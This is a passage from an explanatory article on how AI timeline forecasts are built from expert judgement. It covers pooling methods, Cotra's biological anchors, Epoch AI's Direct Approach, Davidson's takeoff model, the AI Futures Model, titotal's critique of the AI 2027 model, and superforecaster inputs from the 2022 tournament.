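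None of the 49 studies was about AI. Their subjects include volcanoes, invasive carp and food prices after Brexit, and each used between 7 and 21 seed questions. Organisers could write similar questions about chip prices or spending from obscure historical data, but they couldn't do so for the training requirement, because no answers are known. Resolved forecasts of AI capabilities are also scarce. The 2022 tournament had produced four by mid-2025, and one mistaken belief about language models could have made an expert wrong on all four. The calibration score treats seed questions as independent, so it would count that mistake four times.

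Experts can't be weighted by reputation instead, because good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, as Cooke writes in the magazine Resources. Most AI panels therefore weight their members equally or, like LEAP, adjust only for who took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of LEAP's respondents but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave them less weight to correct for this, and the overall results barely changed.

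### Ranges for a whole panel

Reports on panels often give the median of the members' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. The range between these medians can be far too narrow to be the panel's 90% interval. Suppose a third expert joins the two above and gives a 90% interval of 6 to 8 months for the doubling time. The median 5th percentile is then 6 and the median 95th percentile is 8, so the range is the same as the third expert's interval. In a linear pool of all three, this range has a probability of only 30%, because the other two experts put nearly all their probability elsewhere.

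Such a range shows roughly how unsure a typical member is, but not how much the members disagree. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar compared ranges of this kind from the 2022 tournament with the intervals in Epoch AI's 2023 model, but cautioned that the two are not directly comparable.

The method of combining answers can change the width of the combined range, as it did for LEAP's forecasts of the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. Murphy and colleagues also fitted a curve to each expert's percentiles and combined the curves in a linear pool. The middle half of that pool runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is about 1.4 times as wide as the range between the two medians.

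LEAP used pools like this one to calculate that, overall, 49% of the variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The split differs from question to question. For AI-assisted work, experts' own uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it accounts for 41% for both 2027 and 2030.

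These shares depend on the experts' stated ranges, which may be too narrow. In experiments, typical 90% intervals would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to be well calibrated. If the same were true of LEAP's experts, individual experts' uncertainty would make up about 85% of the variance. The panel also gave no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so the variances depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves.

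### Pooling inputs or pooling results

When experts supply inputs for a model, the modeller can pool the inputs and run the model once, or run it separately for each expert and pool the results. Suppose two experts agree that the gap in the toy model is 6 OOM, but one expects effective compute to grow by 1.0 OOM a year and the other by 0.25. Their forecasts imply waits of 6 and 24 years, which average 15. Averaging the growth rates instead gives 0.625 OOM a year and a wait of 9.6 years.

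Averaging different growth rates always gives a shorter wait than averaging the waits, because a decrease in the growth rate lengthens the wait by more than an equal increase shortens it. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected wait is 15 years. The 9.6 years obtained by averaging the growth rates would be correct only if growth were halfway between the two forecasts, which neither expert predicts. Even the 15-year figure doesn't show that the experts disagree about whether the threshold will be reached within a decade.

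The linear pool avoids this problem when the experts disagree about only one input. If the modeller picks one of the two growth rates at random and calculates the wait from it, the wait is 6 years half the time and 24 years half the time, the same result as pooling the waits directly.

If they disagree about two inputs, the order matters even for the linear pool. Suppose one expert expects a gap of 8 OOM and growth of 1.0 OOM a year, while the other expects a gap of 4 and growth of 0.5. Both expect to wait eight years. But if the modeller pools the gaps and the growth rates separately, the simulation will also pair each expert's gap with the other's growth rate:

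| | Growth of 1.0 OOM a year | Growth of 0.5 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4 OOM | 4 years | 8 years |
| Gap of 8 OOM | 8 years | 16 years |

Half the runs now give 4 or 16 years, although the experts agreed on eight.

Now suppose that the expert with the small gap also expects fast growth, and the one with the large gap expects slow growth. Their own forecasts are 4 and 16 years, but pooling the inputs separately produces the same table. The modeller can't tell from the table whether the experts' forecasts agreed or differed by a factor of four. In both cases, separate pooling discards the link between each expert's two answers, which amounts to assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated.

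The remedy is to pick one expert at random in each run and use all of that expert's answers together. This works only if every expert answers every question. When hardware specialists forecast chip prices and economists forecast spending, the modeller has to pool each input separately and ask an extra question about how the inputs are related. The method also can't be used with published panel medians, because they don't show which answers came from the same person.

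## How do judgements enter a multi-step forecasting model?

Published models have more inputs than the toy model. For inputs they can't measure, modellers use their own estimates, a poll of colleagues or a figure from an earlier model. Some of these guesses hardly affect the forecast, while others can move it by decades.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra had no single way to estimate the training requirement, so her 2020 model uses six, each starting from a quantity in biology.

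The lowest estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and the highest from the computation in all animals' nervous systems over evolution. Another assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, but differ in the length of the stretches of activity the AI must learn from.

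Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough. The table shows how her weights produce a probability for a year in which a developer can afford 10^35 FLOP of effective compute. The chances in the third column are invented for the example.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |
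| Brain-sized network, short stretch | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Brain-sized network, medium stretch | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, long stretch | 15% | 15% | 2.3% |
| Genome | 10% | 65% | 6.5% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 47% |

This is a linear pool, except that it averages one person's hypotheses instead of several people's answers. Moving half the weight on the medium stretch to the long one would lower the total to 42%. Biologists can count the bytes in a genome, but no one can tell by measurement whether that number is relevant to training an AI, so the weights matter at least as much as the biology.

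Cotra also needed three growth forecasts to work out what a developer could afford. She expected hardware price-performance to double every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US output. She had past data for all three rates, but had to judge for herself where each trend would end. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

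### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to get the training requirement from measurements of language models instead. It started from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to the results of many training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the amount of text it learns from. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable.

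The excess loss over E is also the average evidence, per token, that a machine wrote the text. An ideal reasoner would need ten times as much text to detect a machine with a tenth of the excess loss. So a machine that must pass as a human expert over a longer text needs a smaller excess loss, and the formula gives the compute required to reach it.

The exponents α and β are 0.34 and 0.28. If developers split compute optimally between N and D, the excess loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15. Cutting the excess loss to a tenth therefore takes about 10^6.5 times as much compute.

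This greatly magnifies any uncertainty about how much text a judge needs. In Epoch AI's staff poll, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the slowdown factor are 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) apart. The formula turns that into nearly 10 OOM of training requirement, or more than ten years in the toy model. (A higher factor gives a lower requirement, because it means that human judges are easier to fool.)

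| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Scaling law | Measurements of models trained on internet text |
| Length of text over which the machine must pass as an expert | Staff poll |
| Slowdown factor | Staff poll |
| Past growth in chip speed and in spending | Records |
| Past algorithmic progress | Measurements in computer vision |
| How far that progress carries over, and where it ends | Staff polls |
| Yearly gains from specialised chips | Staff poll, with a cap of 250-fold in total |
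| Growth of the world economy | Centred on an OECD projection |
| Largest share of world output spent on one run | Researchers' tentative estimate |

Epoch AI then corrected the compute requirement twice. It lowered the probability of small requirements, because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also reasoned that other routes to such an AI might need less compute than imitating human text, so the method gives a figure closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. The researchers thought this limit was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, so they multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30, and 10^39 became 10^35.

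Even an input measured from records can depend on a judgement about which records better predict the future. In October 2023, Epoch AI switched from the spending trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. Its 80% range for yearly growth in spending rose from 34–91% to 146–246%. Moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second cuts the wait in the toy model from 8.5 years to 6.2.

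The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The probability that it has arrived rises only from 85% in 2050 to 91% in 2100, because the model limits algorithmic progress and the share of world output that anyone will spend. If the requirement is still unmet when growth slows, it may remain unmet for a long time.

### Davidson's takeoff model

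Both of these models treat AI research as something people do without much help from AI. Davidson (2023) dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

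The most important new input is the gap in effective compute between training an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and training one that can do them all. Davidson's best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. He describes such estimates as guesses "weakly informed by evidence" from machine learning and biology. He took the training requirement for the AI that can do all the tasks from Cotra.

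He started with a calculation much like the toy model's and added to it step by step:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| 4 OOM at an average of 0.5 OOM a year | 8 |
| More detailed model of human investment, with bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, with AI automating part of the work | 5 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 |

Automation makes such a difference because it speeds up further automation. When AI takes over some research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, which gives developers more effective compute and lets them train AI that can take over more tasks. AI also makes the economy grow faster, which provides more money for training runs. Davidson modelled research with growth equations in which each improvement takes more effort than the last, though increasing effort or automation can offset this.

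The median falls again in the simulation, from five years to three, partly because simulated gaps are typically smaller than 4 orders of magnitude, since a low training requirement rules out a large gap, and partly because AI automates research more easily than other work in some runs.

Davidson's median date for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks is 2043, and the 10th percentile of his simulation is about 2029. He compares the median with 2053 for Cotra's model, which uses the same distribution for the training requirement. His median is ten years earlier because his model has a higher ceiling on spending, includes help from AI, and allows work to be automated sooner by running AI on enormous amounts of compute. The two dates are not independent evidence about when such an AI will arrive, because an error in Cotra's training requirement would make both wrong.

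### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each entered their own estimates, so the model produced two forecasts. According to the group, only some of the values are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses.

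The original version began with METR's measurements of time horizon. The modellers estimated how the horizon grows with effective compute and extrapolated to the amount needed to train a model with a horizon long enough for an automated coder. They then forecast when effective compute would reach that level, allowing for AI's growing contribution to research.

A forecaster has to judge how long a horizon an AI needs to qualify as an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimate was initially three years, at an 80% success rate. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

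The cut can't be responsible for all of that change. The same update switched to a newer version of METR's measurements, added data on new models, and shortened Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much each revision mattered. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and the longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, so a three-year horizon was 12 doublings away and a one-year horizon 10.4. With steady doubling, the waits would be:

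| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 5.5 years | 4.0 years |
| One year | 4.8 years | 3.5 years |

The new doubling time shortens the forecast by 1.3 to 1.5 years, while the lower requirement shortens it by only 0.5 to 0.7. (Kokotajlo's own forecasts were shorter because his model lets AI speed up research and makes each doubling of the horizon easier than the last.) Lifland's forecast also suggests that the doubling time mattered more, because his median moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030, and the update does not mention a cut in his required horizon.

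Claude Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast through both its measured horizon and his impression of it. This isn't necessarily double counting, because the horizon measures AI's progress so far and his impression was about how much progress remains. But it is hard for one person to separate the two.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses coding uplift, the speed-up that engineers get from AI. In a simplified version of the method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

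His starting value of 2 was a compromise between very different figures:

| Uplift today | Source | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 months |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The AI Futures Project says Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. The method makes the requirement less important and present uplift, which is surprisingly hard to measure, more important. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

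The doubling time also involved judgement. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The later figure came from users of a model that was ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects think the doubling time is longer.

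When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less, because researchers also do other things. According to the formula in METR (2026), if AI multiplies the amount of code produced by M and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spend coding. If they spend half their time coding, eight times as much code makes research 2.8 times as fast, and twenty times as much makes it 4.5 times as fast.

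The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The modellers extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an automated coder. They expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, which is slower than it has grown at Anthropic. At sixfold growth, making the revenue guess ten times as high would move the forecast date of the automated coder 1.3 years later.

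Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, with the largest on uplift, and the model combines the results as a weighted mixture. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in his forecast. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and already knew roughly when they expected an automated coder. They say they tried not to look at the results first, but may have leaned towards their existing views without realising it. Lifland had seen the simplified uplift results before he set his own uplift inputs.

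### Sensitivity analysis

A modeller can find out which guesses matter through sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and seeing how far the result moves. In the toy model, adding 1 OOM to the gap adds 1.1 years to the wait, while raising hardware growth from 0.15 to 0.17 OOM a year shortens it by less than two months. A modeller with limited access to an expert should therefore ask about the gap first.

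The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. One of them, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, can outweigh most of the others. Changing this input alone can move the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In December 2025, switching to steady doubling moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034. Nobody can measure this input well, because a few years of data hardly show the difference between a steady trend and a slightly accelerating one.

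The measured inputs matter less. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its analysis that had inflated the 50% time horizons of recent models, and the correction lowered some of them by as much as 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, starting 20% lower delays the forecast by only about six weeks. However, the correction was smaller for older models, so it also made the trend slightly less steep, which adds a delay that grows the further ahead the forecast extends.

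Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, built his own model with eight inputs and no time horizons. Its central equation gives the growth rate of software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, the effect on the rest is the same as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute help, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same research effort yields half as much growth if β is 0.3 and a tenth as much if β is 1.

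Kwa describes his input values as essentially educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking people. His median date for AI that can do 99% of AI research and development was mid-2032. For his sensitivity analysis, he fixed one input at a series of values and let the others vary at random. The two inputs that mattered most were β and the amount of extra effective compute needed to automate more tasks. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of his range, moved the median to 2034. Assuming that going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute moved it to 2036.

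The relative importance of labour and compute made little difference in the model, although one might expect it to matter a lot. Both were growing so quickly that research sped up either way. Results like this can save forecasters from arguing over an input that doesn't affect their conclusion.

Sensitivity analysis can only test what is in the model. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down. Apart from slower growth in staff and compute after 2029, his equation has no input for a stall, so varying its eight inputs can't show how likely one is. Testing a model's structure requires building another model with different assumptions. Kwa did this, though his model shares many assumptions with the original.

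### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published an earlier forecasting model to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. The model predicted when AI would be a "superhuman coder", a somewhat higher bar than the automated coder. That June, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through its method and code and wrote the most detailed criticism of the guesswork in such models.

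titotal's main objection was that the shape of a curve, which the forecasters had simply chosen, largely determined the answer. They gave about 40% of the probability to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are:

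4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user lowered the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The original forecast also treated the 10% figure as certain.

One of the forecasters' reasons for the curve was that the step from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal found their reasons too weak to support such an unusual formula. He also showed that two accelerating curves fitted METR's data almost equally well, although one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

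He made a similar complaint about the group's preferred version of the model, which starts from RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. But the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of that estimate, and one forecaster's range was mostly earlier than the curve implied. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their dates. Still, a reader who saw the curve in the write-up could easily have thought it produced the forecast.

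titotal offered no model of his own, because he expected that it would be shaky too. He recommended plans that don't depend on knowing how AI will develop, and objected most strongly to people making life decisions on the basis of the forecast.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits important limitations and a few errors. With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. But the group rejected the conclusion that the model was bad. It argued that people have to make some guess about when powerful AI will arrive, that without a model they would rely on intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compared the modeling to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people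 for a conflict without predicting its course.

The correction supports both sides. titotal could find the errors only because the group had published its formulas and code, and nobody could have checked an unexplained hunch in the same way. But a forecast that moved by more than two years when outsiders fixed it didn't deserve much confidence. The group's next model, published that December, gave a date for the superhuman coder three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The group attributed the change mostly to better modelling, especially of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. We would expect this from titotal's criticism, since changes to the model's structure had moved the date more than new evidence about AI had.

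None of this shows that the early dates were wrong. In August 2026 the group estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in its scenario, although the group was assessing its own prediction.

### Adjusting the result

A Monte Carlo simulation reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the model is wrong. Several modellers therefore adjust the result by hand to reflect their overall view. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible slowdown from a shortage of training data. He had also followed his instinct to adjust the *AI 2027* model's result, and was glad he had.

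Kokotajlo added one year to his own result at the time. In August 2026 he instead subtracted a month, because the pace of progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario pointed to an earlier date. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

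Davidson also adjusted his results by eye. His model left out sudden jumps in ability and delays in training and deploying AI. The first could make the transition from 20% to 100% automation faster and the second slower, so he widened the distribution and left the middle almost unchanged:

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
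| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Widening a forecast is easier to defend than shifting it, because an unknown mistake could lie in either direction. It is a reason for less confidence but not obviously for a later date. Lifland has some evidence for shifting later, since the errors that critics found in the earlier model had made its forecast too early. But that is only one case, and his adjustment of more than a year and a half was about as large as the effect of all the new evidence and revised inputs in the April 2026 update. He published his median both before and after the adjustment, so a reader who doesn't share his instinct can use the unadjusted one.

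## What happens when a panel's compute forecasts replace the modeller's own?

Most of the inputs described so far came from the people who built the model or from their colleagues. In 2023 Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into two published models, Cotra's and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, and left the other inputs unchanged. With the superforecasters' numbers, the median date for transformative AI (TAI) was about 40 years later in Cotra's model and 29 years later in the Direct Approach model.

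### From three questions to model inputs

The tournament did not ask for the models' inputs directly. It had three questions about computing, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains how each became an input to Cotra's model:

| Tournament question | Forecast for the end of | Input derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of 1 GFLOPS with a widely used processor | 2024, 2030, 2050 | FLOP per dollar, and how fast compute gets cheaper |
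| Compute cost of the largest AI experiment | 2024, 2030, 2050 | Cost of the largest training run, and how fast it grows |
| Gain in training efficiency on ImageNet since AlexNet | 2024, 2030 | How fast better algorithms cut the compute needed |

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, and AlexNet is a program that did very well on it in 2012. The third question is how much less compute it takes to match AlexNet's result.

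One GFLOPS is a billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so the first question is about the price of a chip, while Cotra's model uses the number of operations a dollar buys. To convert the price into operations per dollar, the modeller has to assume how long the chip will run. For example, at ten cents per GFLOPS and three years of constant use, a dollar buys about 9.5×10^17 FLOP.

The rates come from comparing forecasts for two different years. If a quantity grows from *A* to *B* in *n* years, then

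doubling time = *n* × log 2 ÷ log(*B*/*A*)

The median superforecaster expected the largest experiment to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. The forecast doubling time from then until 2050 was 8.4 years, which implies a cost of about $300 million in 2050. Someone who thinks $300 million is a lot for one experiment may never have considered the growth rate it implies.

### Cotra's inputs and the superforecasters'

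| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8×10^18 in 2025 | 7×10^17 in 2024 |
| Compute price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(The first figure in Cotra's column comes from her 2022 update and the others from her 2020 report.)

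Over 25 years, doubling every 2.5 years multiplies spending by about 1,000, while doubling every 8.4 years multiplies it by 8. Cotra's $1 billion would grow to $1 trillion by 2050, although her cap of 1% of US output would limit it to roughly half that. The superforecasters' $35 million would grow to $280 million.

Cotra had worked backwards from what a company could pay if it believed it could train a transformative model. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and she thought one of them might borrow 10 to 50% of its value for such a project. She concluded that a company could spend $100 billion on a single run by 2040, which means spending would double about every two years from 2025. Her model uses a doubling time of 2.5 years because she expected growth to slow after that.

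Many of the superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Their teams argued that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that language models would soon run short of training text. Some suspected that companies had been spending to show off and would soon stop.

Cotra put more weight than the superforecasters' teams on new hardware technologies, such as computers that use light, eventually making compute much cheaper. The teams mentioned these too, but also physical limits and a possible war over Taiwan. Cotra considered this part of her report the most likely to be knowably wrong. She had not interviewed any hardware experts, and thought talking to one could easily change her mind.

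Only on algorithms were the superforecasters more optimistic than Cotra, and in a simple sum this makes up for a lot. Their three rates add up to 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, against 0.33 to 0.39 for hers. Yet the model's results differ much more than this suggests:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
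| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The percentages are the model's probabilities that somebody can afford enough compute to train a transformative AI. A companion post gives a median of 2080 for the superforecasters' inputs, but 2090 fits the model's other results better, since the post also gives about 35% by 2070.

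Spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input, followed by the price of compute. Algorithms seem to matter surprisingly little. When the analysts lengthened the superforecasters' algorithmic halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7, the model's results hardly changed, although by simple arithmetic this would remove almost two orders of magnitude by 2050. This is probably because Cotra limited how far better algorithms can reduce the compute requirement. Once they reach that limit, further progress comes only from hardware and spending, which together add an order of magnitude every four years with her inputs and every nine years with the superforecasters'.

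The "most aggressive" row combines the panel's 5th percentile for prices with its 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms, and the "most conservative" row reverses these percentiles. The tournament experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's inputs than the superforecasters' were, but their median inputs produced similar results. The experts' most aggressive inputs gave 51% by 2050, the only result higher than Cotra's.

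### The same exchange in the Direct Approach

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model. This model had no input matching the tournament's price forecasts, so Hadshar kept Epoch AI's hardware assumptions.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
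| Largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again mattered most, this time closely followed by algorithmic progress. The cost of today's largest run made very little difference, because the gap between $35 million and $60 million is less than a quarter of an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's default growth in spending would cover that gap in about a year, whereas the effect of a difference in growth rates increases every year.

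The superforecasters predicted a halving time of 1.6 years for algorithmic progress, or 0.19 OOM a year. This is faster than Cotra's range of 0.09 to 0.15 and slower than Epoch AI's range. Cotra started from data showing a halving time of 13 to 16 months, then assumed slower progress. Epoch AI used a December 2022 analysis that found a halving time of about nine months. The superforecasters could not have seen that analysis because their tournament had closed two months earlier.

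The range of 0.09 to 0.20 also understates what the superforecasters believed. Their median was 0.19, near the top of the range, but Epoch AI's model treats the uncertainty as a symmetrical bell curve. If Hadshar entered the range unchanged, the model centred it on about 0.145, roughly a quarter below their median.

The post gives Epoch AI's own range as 0.21 to 0.65 in its summary and appendix but as 0.35 to 0.75 in a table between them, with the same median date of 2036. According to the update log of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the default was 0.35 to 0.75 until 31 July 2023 and 0.21 to 0.65 from then until 20 October. Hadshar published on 20 August, so the lower range probably produced the published results. But Hadshar also writes that neither group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's, which is true of the experts only with the older range, so at least part of the post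 was written before the change. This uncertainty affects only Epoch AI's column, because the other two replace this input.

The post also gives a second set of probabilities for 2070, 35% for superforecasters and 46% for experts. These can't be right, because a median date of 2065 requires a probability of at least 50% by 2070. The 35% matches the result of Cotra's model, so it may have been left over from the earlier analysis.

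The dates are all approximate. The model gave a slightly different answer each time, so Hadshar averaged five runs for each result. She excluded three of about fifty runs because they gave dates after 2100 and Epoch AI's staff agreed this was probably a glitch. Three days after she published, Epoch AI fixed two bugs, one of which had sometimes made consecutive runs identical. Errors like these could move a median by a few years, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of 29 years.

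### How well the questions fit the inputs

Neither analysis had a tournament question that exactly matched a model input. The price question asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra had assumed that large companies would pay a half to a third as much. The analysts thought this would explain most of the difference between the tournament's 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar and Cotra's 3.8×10^18. On a logarithmic scale, the discount explains 40 to 65% of the difference. Cotra's figure is also for a year later, and including another year of falling prices at her rate raises the share to 60 to 80%.

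The rest may come from bad data. Many forecasters relied on an out-of-date Wikipedia article linked from the question, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had done this. Cotra's forecast also included improvements specific to machine learning that the question left out, such as less precise arithmetic and faster access to memory. She expected these to give a one-time gain of about sixfold.

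The efficiency question was about a single narrow task, and Cotra expected faster progress on that task than towards transformative AI. She had adjusted her own rate for this difference, but the analysts didn't adjust the superforecasters' figure in their main results because her method wasn't explicit. The mismatch is smaller in Epoch AI's model, which has a separate multiplier for the difference.

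The efficiency forecasts also stopped at 2030, and the analysts extended the rate to 2100. If the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 1.6 years from 2025 to 2100, it would fall by a factor of about 10^14, which no superforecaster predicted. The hardware and spending forecasts ran to 2050, so they needed less extrapolation.

Spending forecasts are harder to substitute. Cotra's forecast assumes that a company has the chance to train a transformative model, which would be an enormous incentive to spend. The superforecasters forecast spending in the world they expected, and most of them thought TAI unlikely, so their low forecasts may partly reflect that doubt. Putting those forecasts into a model in which TAI is within reach combines Cotra's view of what is possible with spending predicted by people who mostly don't share that view. To get a forecast suited to the model, the organisers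 would have had to ask how much companies would spend if investors came to believe that, say, 10^33 FLOP was enough to train a transformative model.

The tournament had no question about the training requirement, so Cotra's estimate of it stayed unchanged. Someone who thinks the requirement is low could accept all the superforecasters' numbers and still expect TAI soon, because compute would not have to grow much more to reach it. The 40-year delay therefore applies only to people who share Cotra's view of the requirement.

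### Why the model's 35% became 3.75% in the survey

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives transformative AI (TAI) a probability of about 35% by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave TAI a 3.75% chance by the same year. 78 superforecasters took the survey and only 31 or 32 answered each computing question, but the model still gives 35% with inputs only from people who did both.

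The two figures measure different things. The model's figure is based on when somebody can afford the compute, while the survey's is about world output rising 15% above its previous peak. Someone could expect machines to replace most workers without expecting growth that fast. The same respondents gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined in the survey as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation.

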